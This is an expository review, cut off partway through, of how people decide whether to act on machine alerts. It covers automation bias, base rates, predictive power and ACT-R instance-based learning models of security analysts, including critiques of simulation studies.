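# How people decide whether to act on machine alerts: memory-based models and automation bias

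## Machine alerts and the decision to act on them

Security analysts spend much of their working day handling alerts. An intrusion detection system (IDS) monitors the organisation's computer network and sends an alert whenever something may need action. The analyst either opens the logs and investigates or closes the alert. Nurses make the same kind of decision about sepsis warnings, and drivers about collision warnings, usually with less time to think.

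In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed four years of network alerts from the security operations centre of an American supercomputing institute. The centre's team of nine received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though from 2020 a router handled some of them automatically. About 0.01% of the alerts were related to successful attacks, and at least 27% were related to failed attempts. Another 49% were "benign triggers", meaning that the detection rule matched correctly but the event had an ordinary explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that the organisation had decided to tolerate.

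Analysts can't investigate every alert, so they learn which kinds tend not to matter. Sometimes they pass over an important one. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection tool spotted the malware, and staff in Bangalore saw the alert and escalated it to Minneapolis, where it went no further.

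One family of models, based on memory for individual past cases, is designed to predict an analyst's next decision from what earlier alerts looked like, what the analyst did about them and how things turned out. Judging such a model requires defining some terms first, because a prediction that an analyst will ignore an alert means little unless we know when ignoring one is a mistake.

### Four outcomes, two kinds of response

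An alert is a correct warning if there is a problem and a false alarm if there isn't. Silence is a miss if there is a problem and correct if there isn't. Benign triggers count here as false alarms because they require no action. Analysts often distinguish the two, and the practitioners Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed attributed most so-called false positives to benign triggers.

Lowering the threshold for an alert reduces misses but increases false alarms. In safety work, designers usually set the threshold very low because a miss can be a disaster. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as the fail-safe approach and links it to the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms respond more slowly or less often to later alerts.

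*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) calls the two ways people respond to a warning system compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting as if there is a problem when the machine gives an alert. Reliance means carrying on as normal when the machine is silent. According to a review by Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, false alarms reduce compliance, while misses reduce reliance and lead people to resume monitoring for themselves. Most recent work on AI advice uses "reliance" more widely, for any dependence on a machine, and the word has that wider sense from here on unless otherwise noted.

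People often don't fully adjust to a machine's errors. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how valid the indicator was, but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end.

### Trust, calibration and automation bias

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) uses the standard definition of trust by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, which is the attitude that an automated agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and Drnec and colleagues argue that it can't be inferred from that attitude. Some people report high trust and then do the job by hand, while others report low trust and rely on a poor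 machine anyway, particularly when they are busy. Self-confidence, workload and perceived risk also affect whether trust leads to reliance. This is a reason to model decisions directly instead of asking people how much they trust the machine.

Calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a machine and how reliable it is in the situation at hand. The term also applies to trust, which Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, call calibrated when belief in a system's trustworthiness agrees with the facts. Assessing either kind of calibration requires independent evidence of how well the machine performs. Rehman surveyed 342 AI users about whether their trust fitted their chosen system, and notes that the answers measure only perceived calibration.

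*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice.

Automation bias means reaching a decision by accepting a machine's output, or its silence, in place of one's own checking. Skitka, in the NASA report *Automation*, describes two errors that can follow. A commission error happens when someone follows a machine's directive or warning without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the machine did not detect it. The first is compliance with a wrong alert, and the second is reliance, in the narrow sense, on the machine's silence when there was a problem. *Deciding with the machine* (2026) gives the example of a novice nurse who delays reporting a patient's decline because "the system did not flag anything", which is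 an omission error.

An analyst who escalates an alert without reading it shows automation bias even if the attack turns out to be real, because they skipped the check. An analyst who checks carefully will still sometimes be fooled, but that error isn't automation bias.

### A worked example of the base rate

Suppose 1 event in 1,000 on a network is an attack. The detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. Over 100,000 events, it produces the following results:

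| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Silence | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are real, or about 9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer directly:

P(attack | alert) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

The detector classifies 99% of all events correctly, but 91% of its alerts are wrong. Harmless events outnumber attacks 999 to 1, so the 1% of them that it misclassifies far outnumber the attacks it catches. The share of events that are attacks is the base rate, and people who leave it out of their estimate commit the base-rate fallacy. When the detector raises no alert, it is wrong only once in 98,902 times, so an analyst who never checks those events will almost always be right.

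Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to network security, with less favorable numbers. A small installation might log a million records a day and suffer two intrusions, each touching ten records, which makes the base rate 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected security officers using such a detector to learn to ignore every alert, even if there were few enough to check them all. He based this conjecture on research on power stations, mills and ships, since nobody had yet run the experiment in intrusion detection.

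When only 9% of alerts are real, an analyst with perfect judgement would dismiss 999 of the 1,098 alerts. To an observer, the analyst would seem to be grossly neglecting the machine, even though the decisions are perfectly calibrated.

This doesn't justify ignoring every alert. If all the alerts looked alike, investigating one would be worthwhile whenever a missed attack cost more than about 11 times as much as an investigation (1 divided by 0.09), and a serious breach costs far more than that. The case for dismissing alerts therefore depends on analysts having limited time and on alerts not all looking alike. An analyst who uses the source, the machine affected and the history of similar alerts to pick out the likely attacks is doing the job well. Cruder habits are common under pressure. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu,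 Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity and relying on the tool's own severity score, all of which leave blind spots that a capable attacker can use.

### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

The same example shows why we can't establish overreliance from how often someone accepts alerts. The table shows four imaginary analysts working through the 1,098 alerts. Its last two columns give predictive power, explained below.

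| Analyst | Alerts acted on | Attacks found | Positive predictive power | Negative predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges perfectly | 99 | 99 | 100% | 100% |
| Picks at random | 99 | about 9 | 9% | 91% |
| Acts on everything | 1,098 | 99 | 9% | undefined |
| Dismisses everything | 0 | 0 | undefined | 91% |

The first two accept alerts at an identical rate, and one of them lets about 90 attacks through.

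Researchers have tried to make the acceptance rate more informative by comparing it with a benchmark. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that there is no agreed normal rate and collects three tests for excessive acceptance. One is whether people accept advice more often than the system is accurate. The result depends heavily on which accuracy is used. Someone who acts on every alert has a 100% acceptance rate, which is barely above the detector's 99% accuracy over all events but far above the 9% accuracy of its alerts. Another test is whether people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. This test is better because it looks at good and bad advice separately, but even the random analyst passes it, by accepting both at the same rate.

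The third test compares the person's decision with the one they would have made alone. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* counts reliance as excessive if people accept wrong advice when they would have been right alone more often than they accept right advice when they would have been wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same idea by recording a first decision, showing the advice, and checking whether the person switches. It counts a switch from a correct decision to a wrong one as over-reliance. If the person and the machine agreed from the start, the measure can't show whether the person relied on the machine. The measure works well in a laboratory but fits an alert queue badly, because the analyst usually learns of the event from the alert and so has no earlier decision to compare.

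Predictive power avoids that difficulty. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, compute it on the person's choices. A true positive is a choice to rely on the machine when it was right, and a false positive is a choice to rely on it when it was wrong. A true negative is a choice not to rely on it when it was wrong, and a false negative is a choice not to rely on it when it was right. Then:

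Positive predictive power = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Negative predictive power = true negatives / (true negatives + false negatives)

In the alert queue, positive predictive power is the share of acted-on alerts that were real, and negative predictive power is the share of dismissed alerts that were false. "Positive predictive value" usually describes the alerts themselves, so in the example it is 9% whatever the analyst does. Positive predictive power depends on the analyst's decisions, and rises above 9% only if the analyst can tell real alerts from false ones.

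The usual alternative is d′, a statistic from signal detection theory that measures how well someone separates signals from noise. Lebiere and colleagues prefer predictive power because it accounts for how common reliable and unreliable cases are, as calibration must by definition, whereas d′ bears on calibration only indirectly. However, predictive power changes with the base rate, so a score means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing. The analyst who dismisses everything scores 91% on negative predictive power without any skill.

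### What a prediction would be good for

One use of memory-based models is in designing alerts. An alert system should be judged by how many attacks the detector and the analyst catch together. Suppose a sensitive detector flags 99% of attacks but has raised so many false alarms that the analyst acts on only half of the real alerts. Together they catch just under 50% of attacks. If a detector flags 90% and the analyst acts on 80% of those, they catch 72%. A designer can measure the detector's rate in testing but has to guess the analyst's, and no fixed rule predicts it. In driving research, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites repeated findings that false alarms reduce compliance. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without them, even though the warnings had a false alarm rate above 20%.

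Training can also affect how people judge alerts. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes work by Varun Dutt and colleagues, who trained people on simulated IDS alerts and then tested them on a set in which 32% were real. Those who had trained with 52% real alerts caught more threats and wrongly flagged fewer harmless events than those who had trained with 12%. Both training rates were 20 points away from the test rate, so similarity to the test rate can't explain the difference. A model that reproduced such effects would let trainers try out many mixtures of alerts before using them to train people.

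Misplaced trust is easiest to correct before it does damage. Drnec and colleagues point out that once someone has acted inappropriately on a machine's output, it is too late to prevent the act, so they want to use physiological signals to predict the decision that precedes it. A memory model would instead predict the decision from the person's history with the machine. Lebiere and colleagues use a memory model to simulate an adversary who tampers with an aid to spoil its user's calibration of trust, and to investigate which pattern of tampering would do the most harm.

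A model may correctly predict that an analyst will dismiss the next alert, but that doesn't show whether the dismissal is good judgement or the start of another breach like the one at Target. Judging the decision also requires an estimate of how likely that particular alert is to be real.

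## How an instance memory model predicts a choice

An instance-based learning (IBL) model stores each of an analyst's past experiences as an instance containing the situation's cues, the choice and the outcome. To predict the next choice, the model averages the outcomes of past escalations and past dismissals separately, giving most weight to recent, frequent and similar cases, and selects the option with the higher average. A delta rule keeps one running estimate instead of individual cases.

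Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere (2003) proposed the theory behind these models in *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making*. It covers tasks in which conditions keep changing, partly because of the learner's own decisions. An early application was a simulated water purification plant. According to the theory, beginners start with rules of thumb and rely more on remembered cases as they gain experience.

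ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a theory of human cognition that is also a programming environment, supplies the mathematical rules for how memories strengthen, fade and come to mind. The averaging step, blending, goes back to Lebiere's 1999 model of mental arithmetic. Programming in ACT-R takes a lot of technical knowledge, so Lejarraga, Dutt and Gonzalez (2010), in *Instance-based Learning*, built a simpler model in Microsoft Excel for repeated choices between two options. Gonzalez and Dutt (2011), in *Instance-Based Learning*, extended it to tasks where people could try both options without consequence before making one choice that counted.

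### The decision cycle

Gonzalez (2023), in *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents*, divides a decision into recognition, judgment, choice, execution and feedback. For an alert, the steps are:

1. An alert arrives with certain cues, such as its severity and source, and the model searches memory for instances with similar cues.
2. For each option, the model blends the outcomes of those instances into an expected value. If memory holds nothing similar, it uses a rule of thumb or a value that the modeller supplied in advance.
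3. The model selects the option with the highest expected value.
4. It carries out that option, for example by escalating the alert.
5. When the outcome becomes known, the model stores it with the cues and the choice.

The person's memory is therefore slightly different when the next alert arrives, so they can respond differently to the same alert on Tuesday than they did on Monday.

Researchers vary the third step. Gonzalez and Dutt add inertia, a fixed probability that the model repeats its previous choice without using memory. In *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory*, Malloy, Rajput and colleagues (2026) make the choice itself partly random, so the model is more likely to choose the better option but does not always do so.

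### Activation, retrieval and blending

Three equations do the work. The first gives each instance an activation, which measures how available it is in memory. The version here follows Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, who modelled people playing hackers in a computer game:

Activation = ln(Σ t^(−d)) + MP × Σ similarity + noise

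The first sum runs over every occasion when the instance occurred, where t is the number of steps since that occasion and d is the decay. With a decay of 0.5, an occurrence one step ago contributes 1 and an occurrence four steps ago contributes 0.5. An instance that occurred on both occasions has a total of 1.5, so both repetition and recency raise activation.

The second sum runs over the cues. Cranford and colleagues score the similarity of two numbers from 0 for an exact match to −1 for the largest possible difference, so a poor match lowers activation. The mismatch penalty, MP, sets by how much. The noise is a fresh random draw with an average of zero, so two people with identical histories can choose differently.

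The second equation turns activations into retrieval probabilities:

Retrieval probability of instance i = e^(activation of i / T) / Σ e^(activation of j / T)

The sum in the denominator covers all the instances of the option being considered, including i, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature. When T is low, the most active instance gets nearly all the probability, and when T is high, the instances get nearly equal shares.

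The third equation gives the blended value of an option:

Blended value = Σ (retrieval probability × outcome)

This weighted average resembles an expected value, except that its probabilities describe what comes to mind instead of what is likely to happen, and the two can differ greatly. Lebiere and colleagues use a more general form of blending that finds the answer most similar to the remembered outcomes. When outcomes are ordinary numbers, that answer is the weighted average.

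### A worked example

Suppose an analyst sees an alert with a severity of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The analyst has escalated three alerts before. One turned out to be a real attack, worth +5, and two were false alarms, worth −5 each. The decay is 0.5, the mismatch penalty is 1, the temperature is 1 and there is no noise.

| Past escalation | Steps ago | Outcome | Recency term | Similarity term | Activation | Retrieval probability |
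|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 0.9 | 1 | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.554 |
| Severity 0.8 | 4 | −5 | −0.69 | −0.10 | −0.79 | 0.251 |
| Severity 0.2 | 2 | −5 | −0.35 | −0.70 | −1.05 | 0.195 |

Blended value = (0.554 × 5) + (0.251 × −5) + (0.195 × −5) ≈ +0.54

If dismissing an alert is worth 0, the model escalates. Two of the three remembered outcomes are bad, but the good one carries more weight because it is both the most recent and an exact match.

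Without the similarity term, the retrieval probabilities are 0.453, 0.227 and 0.320. The blended value falls to about −0.47 and the model dismisses the alert. Most of the change comes from the past alert with severity 0.2. It is a poor guide to an alert with severity 0.9, but it happened fairly recently, and retrieval now depends only on recency.

### What the parameters do

The mismatch penalty controls how far the model generalises. A penalty of 0 is the same as leaving similarity out, and with a very large penalty only exact matches count. In the example, the decision switches from dismissing to escalating as the penalty rises past about 0.44. ACT-R's default is 1.

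Decay controls how quickly old experiences lose influence, and its ACT-R default is 0.5. Researchers disagree more about the value of noise. Cranford and colleagues use 0.25 and call it the default, while Gonzalez and Dutt write that ACT-R has no default for noise and that the average over many studies is about 0.45. Malloy and colleagues list 0.5 for noise and 0.25 for decay.

Temperature causes the most confusion because researchers set it in different ways. Lejarraga and colleagues, Gonzalez and Dutt, and Gonzalez in 2023 all tie it to the noise:

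T = noise × √2

Under this rule, a noise of 0.25 gives a temperature of 0.35. Cranford and colleagues use the same noise but set the temperature to 1, which gives the most active instances no extra weight beyond what their activations already give them. Lowering the temperature to 0.35 raises the blended value in the worked example from +0.54 to about +3.6. Without the similarity term, the value is still about +1.6, so the model escalates with or without it, and similarity no longer determines the choice.

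Temperature also changes the effect of a given decay. If two experiences each happened once and match the present equally well, the weight of each, apart from noise, is t^(−d/T), so decay and temperature affect the weights only through their ratio. The last column of the table applies this formula to published settings.

| Model and data | Decay | Noise | Temperature | Weight of an experience four steps old, relative to one a step old |
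|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cranford and colleagues, hacking game | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 50% |
| Gonzalez and Dutt, six problems, free sampling | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 35% |
| Gonzalez and Dutt, six problems, every choice paid | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 23% |
| Lejarraga and colleagues, tournament problems | 5 | 1.5 | 2.12 | 4% |
| Gonzalez and Dutt, tournament problems, every choice paid | 5.27 | 1.46 | 2.06 | 3% |
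| Gonzalez and Dutt, tournament problems, free sampling | 8.79 | 1.17 | 1.65 | 0.06% |

In the Technion Prediction Tournament, research teams competed to predict people's choices between a safe option and a risky one. Gonzalez and Dutt suggest that its problems were more varied, which made outcomes harder to remember and led people to rely on the most recent ones. That may be right, but their fitted decay differs by a factor of 30 between data sets, so it seems safer to treat it as a setting that suits a particular task than as the speed at which people forget. Anyone applying it to an alert queue should check it there first.

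### Starting instances and rare events

A model with an empty memory has nothing to blend, so the modeller has to supply some starting instances. Lejarraga and colleagues give each option one imaginary outcome of 30, set high so that the model tries both options early on. Since neither option ever yields 30, nothing refreshes these instances and they soon fade.

They illustrate this with a choice between a risky option, which pays $4 with 80% probability and otherwise nothing, and a safe option, which pays $3. In their ten-trial run, both options start with a blended value of 30. The model happens to pick the risky option first and receives $4, which lowers that option's value to 8.29, so it picks the safe option next. On the third trial, the risky option pays nothing. That zero then has a retrieval probability of 0.87, and the model returns to the safe option. By the tenth trial, the zero's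 retrieval probability has fallen to 0.02, and the model has chosen the risky option four times in a row.

Starting instances can also represent what people know before they begin. Cranford and colleagues use seven. Five are drawn at random from the experiences a player might have had in the practice round, so simulated players start with different experiences. The other two represent the game's instructions, which explain that attacking is safe when there is no warning and may lead to a loss when there is one. For a security analyst, such instances might come from training or from a colleague's opinion of the detector. The modeller has to guess them, and the guess affects the first few decisions most.

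The fading zero is an example of a more general pattern, in which people who learn about a gamble from experience tend to act as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are. Gonzalez and Dutt describe a choice between a certain $3 and a 10% chance of $32, which is worth slightly more on average. Among people who read a description of the odds, 48% chose the gamble, compared with 20% of those who sampled the options first and 24% of those who learned over repeated paid choices. IBL models reproduce this pattern because a rare outcome has usually occurred only a few times and not recently, so it gets little weight in the blend. An alert that is real one time in ten has the same structure as the gamble, and on this account an analyst would dismiss it more often than the odds justify.

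### Three levels of fit

A claim that an IBL model "predicts human decisions" can refer to three different achievements.

The least demanding test of a model is whether it matches a group average. Lejarraga and colleagues adjusted decay and noise until 100 simulated participants took the risky option about as often as real participants did across 60 problems. With the same settings, their model then predicted the average choices on 60 new problems better than any model in the tournament. This was a proper test because the model had not been fitted to the new problems. However, a model can match the average and still be wrong about everyone in the group. If five analysts escalate every alert and five escalate none, a model that escalates half the alerts at random matches the group average but not the behavior of any analyst. Averages also don't distinguish well between theories. In Gonzalez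 and Dutt's comparison on the tournament's new problems, where every choice was paid, a simple reinforcement-learning rule, which adjusts its estimate of an option after each payoff, did slightly better than their IBL model.

A second approach estimates the parameters separately for each person. One analyst might get a high decay and another a low one, which would capture a difference in how much they rely on the latest alerts. The approach needs many decisions per person because decay and temperature partly offset each other, so several combinations of the two may fit a short record of choices about equally well.

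The third approach puts a person's own history into the model's memory. Everyone can then have the same parameters, and the predictions differ because the experiences differ. In Cranford and colleagues' simulations, random starting instances and noise were enough to produce a wide range of behaviour from a single set of parameters. To follow a real player instead of a simulated one, Cranford and colleagues propose model-tracing, which replaces the model's past choices and outcomes with the player's after each trial.

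Predicting what a particular analyst will do next requires the second or third approach. Gonzalez notes that researchers have often compared models with people only on average, and argues that they should also test individuals and check the process behind the choice. Checking the process matters because a model can predict a choice correctly even when it retrieves the wrong memories.

### What the model assumes

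The equations only yield a prediction once the modeller has made a number of assumptions. The main ones concern cues, feedback and storage.

Cues:

- The person notices the cues in the model and uses them. Cranford and colleagues, for example, left out the rewards and risks of each target when modelling the final decision to attack, because the warning message covered them on the screen.
- The similarity function matches the person's own sense of what resembles what. Modellers usually apply the same function to everyone and keep it fixed throughout the task.
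- The person consults memory each time. Inertia is the exception, in models that include it.

Feedback:

- The person learns the outcome, and a single number can represent how good or bad it was.
- The outcome is accurate and belongs to the decision that produced it. If it arrives late, the modeller needs an extra rule to divide the credit among earlier decisions.
- The person learns what the other option would have paid only if the task reveals it. The model of Lejarraga and colleagues then stores that outcome just like one the person actually received.

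Storage:

- Every decision leaves a trace, which fades but never disappears. Some versions add a cut-off below which an instance plays no part.
- Only relevant decisions count. In Lebiere and colleagues' model of reliance on an automated aid, decisions about whether to use the aid enter memory, and decisions about when to start a trial don't.
- The modeller decides whether expectations count as experiences. Cranford and colleagues store both what the model expected and what happened, so a hopeful expectation makes the next one more hopeful. Without the stored expectations, their simulated players attacked about 49% of the time, compared with about 79% with them, which was close to the human rate.

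Automation bias casts doubt on several of these assumptions, including that the person looks at the cues. Gonzalez herself calls recognition and feedback the least developed parts of the theory.

### Similarity when an alert is more than a number

The worked example was easy because severity is a single number. A real alert might include a rule name, two network addresses, a time, a line of log text and the history of the machine. The modeller could score each cue separately and take a weighted sum, which is roughly the standard method, but someone has to choose the weights and decide whether a password-guessing alert is more like a port scan or a phishing email.

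Experience makes this harder. Gonzalez cites classic research showing that experts attend to a few telling features while novices search more widely, so a function that fits a new analyst may not fit the same person a year later. Gonzalez and Quesada (2003), in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, suggest that people may struggle with complex, changing tasks because they fail to recognise situations as familiar.

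Poovendran, Stocco and Bushnell (2026), in *AIBL*, replace the hand-made similarity function with neural embeddings. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that inputs with similar content get similar lists. The model compares two lists, a and b, by cosine similarity:

Similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. AIBL (Augmented Instance-Based Learning) discards instances below a similarity threshold and weights the rest by e^activation × similarity. It leaves the recency and frequency terms unchanged.

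When nothing in memory is a good match, an ordinary IBL model still blends whatever it has. AIBL can instead put the unfamiliar case in a separate "surprise" store, where it has no influence on predictions until similar cases recur, by default twice. AIBL also moves faded instances to a "forgotten" store and brings them back if a close match turns up. The surprise store makes the model slower to learn. When a valuable new option appeared in one simulation, AIBL's accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% for a standard IBL model.

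Poovendran and colleagues' experiments suggest that embeddings help with rich data. When sorting newsgroup posts by topic, AIBL, which uses embeddings, was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 53.5% for an IBL model that compared word frequencies. But a method that just looked up the nearest posts using the same embeddings was right 61.7% of the time, so the improvement came from the embeddings, not the model of memory.

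Their test on credit card transactions is closer to an alert queue. AIBL flagged any transaction that was too unlike a stored set of normal ones. It caught 78 of 100 frauds and raised 2 false alarms on 4,900 normal transactions. An IBL model that sorted each variable into three bands caught 49 and raised 38 false alarms. Frauds made up 2% of the test sample but 0.17% of the original data. At that lower base rate, the same error rates would make about 77% of AIBL's flags correct, compared with 97.5% in the test. Two false alarms are too few for a precise estimate. This test also used only similarity and did not blend past outcomes.

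AIBL failed at a card-sorting task in which the correct rule changes without warning. Its accuracy stayed at about 25%, which is chance with four options, and the standard IBL model did no better. Both stored which actions had succeeded, but neither could infer the hidden rule. An analyst makes this kind of inference when they realise that a detector has been wrong about one server since a software update.

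All these tests measured how well AIBL performs a task, and none compared its choices with a person's. Malloy and colleagues cite earlier work that used generative AI models to supply similarity for IBL models of human decisions, so performing a task well and modeling human decisions are compatible aims. But an embedding might place two alerts close together because their text is alike, while an analyst treats them as unrelated because one comes from a test machine. Researchers would have to use embeddings to predict an analyst's decisions to find out whether they capture that analyst's sense of similarity.

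## Models that imitate a security analyst

Predicting an analyst's decisions requires records of real decisions, which are hard to get. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that security professionals are difficult to recruit because their work is sensitive, and that as a result there are few quantitative experiments on their performance. Researchers modeling analysts have therefore used substitutes, including invented memories, paid online workers and software agents.

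### A defender with invented memories

In *Cyber Situation Awareness* (2011), Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez built an instance-based learning (IBL) model of an analyst who guards a small company's network. A web server deals with customers, and a file server behind it holds the programs that employees run. An attacker takes over the web server, uses it to reach the file server, and plants a Trojan horse for an employee to run. The analyst sees 25 events one at a time, of which 8 are malicious, and must decide as early as possible whether the company is under attack. An intrusion detection system (IDS) flags some events, but it raises one false alarm, misses one malicious event and delivers another alert five events late.

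The model first labels each event as malicious or harmless based on four cues: the machine involved, the directory, whether the IDS raised an alert, and whether the operation succeeded. It retrieves the single instance with the highest activation and copies that instance's label, with no blending. Because the alert is only one of the four cues, the model can label an event harmless despite an alert if the event closely resembles a harmless one in memory.

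The model then counts the events it labels malicious. When the count reaches a set number, called the risk tolerance, the model declares an attack and stops the company's online operations. Dutt and colleagues set the tolerance at two, four or six events. The model also has inertia, so 30% of the time it waits for another event whatever the count.

Dutt and colleagues gave the model its experience by putting instances into its memory in advance. In different versions, 25%, 50% or 75% of these were malicious, and the proportion was the same for every kind of event. They ran each version 500 times. With more malicious instances in memory, the model detected more of the malicious events and declared the attack sooner. Lowering the risk tolerance had a similar but smaller effect. Neither change improved precision much, which is the share of events labelled malicious that really were. That makes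 sense, because having more malicious instances of every kind of event in memory makes the model more likely to label any event malicious, including harmless ones.

The results also depend on how the model measures similarity. Dutt and colleagues coded the web server as 1, the file server as 2 and a workstation as 3, and squared the difference between codes. A mismatch between a web server and a workstation therefore counted four times as much as a mismatch between an event with an alert and one without, and nothing about networks justifies that ratio. In *Cyber Situation Awareness through Instance-Based Learning* (2011), Dutt and Gonzalez tried a rule that rewards features two events share and penalises those they don't, so all mismatches count equally. Precision was higher with this rule, but they would need human data to know which rule is closer to how analysts judge similarity.

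### Early and late attacks

In *Cyber Situation Awareness*, a journal article with the same main title as the first paper, Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez (2013) also varied the attacker's timing. An impatient attacker caused the first 8 of the 25 events, and a patient attacker caused the last 8. Malicious events now made up 90% or 10% of the defender's memory, and its risk tolerance was one event or seven. The table shows d′, a measure of how accurately the defender labelled events. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and a negative score means that the defender labelled harmless events as malicious more often than malicious ones.

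| Malicious instances in memory | Risk tolerance | d′, impatient attacker | d′, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 event | 2.71 | −2.63 |
| 90% | 7 events | 2.26 | −2.63 |
| 10% | 1 event | 0.33 | −0.35 |
| 10% | 7 events | −0.06 | −0.29 |

A defender with mostly malicious memories seems to be excellent against an impatient attacker and far worse than guessing against a patient one. Most of the difference probably comes from when the model stops, because Dutt and colleagues score only the events it sees before then. Suppose that it labels nine events in ten as malicious, whatever they are, and has a tolerance of one. It will usually declare an attack at the first event, so its only label is correct against the impatient attacker, whose first event is malicious, and a false alarm against the patient one, whose first event is harmless. With a tolerance of seven, it needs about eight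 events on average to declare an attack, and the patient attacker's sequence begins with 17 harmless ones. That would explain why both tolerances score −2.63 against the patient attacker.

Dutt and colleagues also attribute the poor result against patient attackers to stopping too soon. But if the order of events determines the score, the good result against impatient attackers isn't evidence of skill either.

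The timing results have the same problem. The defender with mostly malicious memories declared an attack after 10% of the malicious events against the patient attacker, compared with 53% against the impatient one. It was quicker against the patient attacker because it usually declared an attack before one had begun. Every run contained an attack, so every declaration counted as a success, and a defender that always declared an attack at the first event would score 100%. The defender with mostly malicious memories succeeded in 97% of runs, and the one with mostly harmless memories in 17%.

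Dutt and colleagues recommend training analysts on cases with many threats, though they warn that this wouldn't prepare analysts for patient attackers. The simulations offer little support for the recommendation because they don't show how much such training would hurt analysts' performance on a day without an attack.

Neither article compares the model with human analysts, though both name a human experiment as the next step. The model uses ACT-R's default values for decay and noise rather than values fitted to human data. It also gets no feedback, on the grounds that defenders rarely find out during an attack whether they were right, so it can't learn that the IDS is unreliable.

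### A test of the training prediction

The same laboratory did test one prediction on people, in the experiment described earlier (Dutt, Ahn and colleagues, *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*). The 38 participants trained on either rare threats (12% of events) or frequent ones (52%). An event counted as a threat if someone outside the company had started it and the IDS had raised an alert, but participants had to work out this rule for themselves. After each training sequence, they learned how many hits, misses and false alarms they had made, but not which events these were.

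In the final test, participants who had trained on frequent threats caught 81% of the threats, while those who had trained on rare threats caught 37%. The paper is inconsistent about false alarms. It describes them as generally more common in the group trained on rare threats, but gives final rates of 4% for that group and 8% for the group trained on frequent threats. The difference wasn't statistically significant either way, so there is little basis for the claim, repeated in later work, that training on frequent threats also reduces false alarms.

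The memory model predicted the higher hit rate, but the reason may be different. In the model, a memory full of threats makes every event look more threatening. Participants' written strategies suggest instead that frequent threats helped them find better cues. The group that trained on frequent threats relied most on who had started the event and whether there was an alert, the two things that defined a threat. Alerts weren't among the other group's five main cues. That group relied most on who had started the event and on the word "malicious", which was not a reliable sign.

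Dutt and colleagues fitted these results with a weighted sum of cues, not with the memory model. They then used the weighted sum to predict how people would perform if only 4% of events were threats, which is closer to real conditions. People trained on frequent threats would catch 76% of threats and raise false alarms on 16% of harmless events. People trained on rare threats would catch 46% and raise false alarms on 4%. About 17% of the first group's flags would be correct, compared with about 32% of the second group's. Training on frequent threats might therefore produce analysts who miss fewer threats but spend more time on false alarms. That could still be worthwhile if missed attacks do enough damage.

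Security knowledge also seems to improve people's use of cues. In *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection*, people used a simplified IDS to identify malicious events and decide whether to declare an attack, much as the model does. Those with more security knowledge caught more malicious events and misclassified fewer harmless ones. Adding threats to the model's memory can't easily reproduce this result, because it changes hits and false alarms in the same direction. To reproduce it, the model would need memories that link particular cues to threats.

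### Copying the best performers

In *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*, Veksler, Buchler and colleagues (2020) started from human decisions. One problem they wanted to solve was the loss of knowledge when shifts change. An analyst spends 12 hours learning what is normal that day, then goes home, often without leaving useful notes. A model of that analyst could highlight the alerts the analyst would have passed on as potential threats.

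The participants were 61 adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, rather than security staff. They judged 280 alerts in four batches. Each alert had a time, a source port number, a country and a short description, and it was a threat only if all four met certain rules. For example, the time had to be between midnight and 5 a.m. and the country had to be Russia or China. The rules stayed on the screen throughout. Half the alerts were threats, and participants got no feedback.

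Four people tied for the highest score on the first three batches, 88.3% correct, and Veksler and colleagues treated these four as the experts. They trained a model on the experts' 720 decisions and tested it on the fourth batch, which had 100 alerts.

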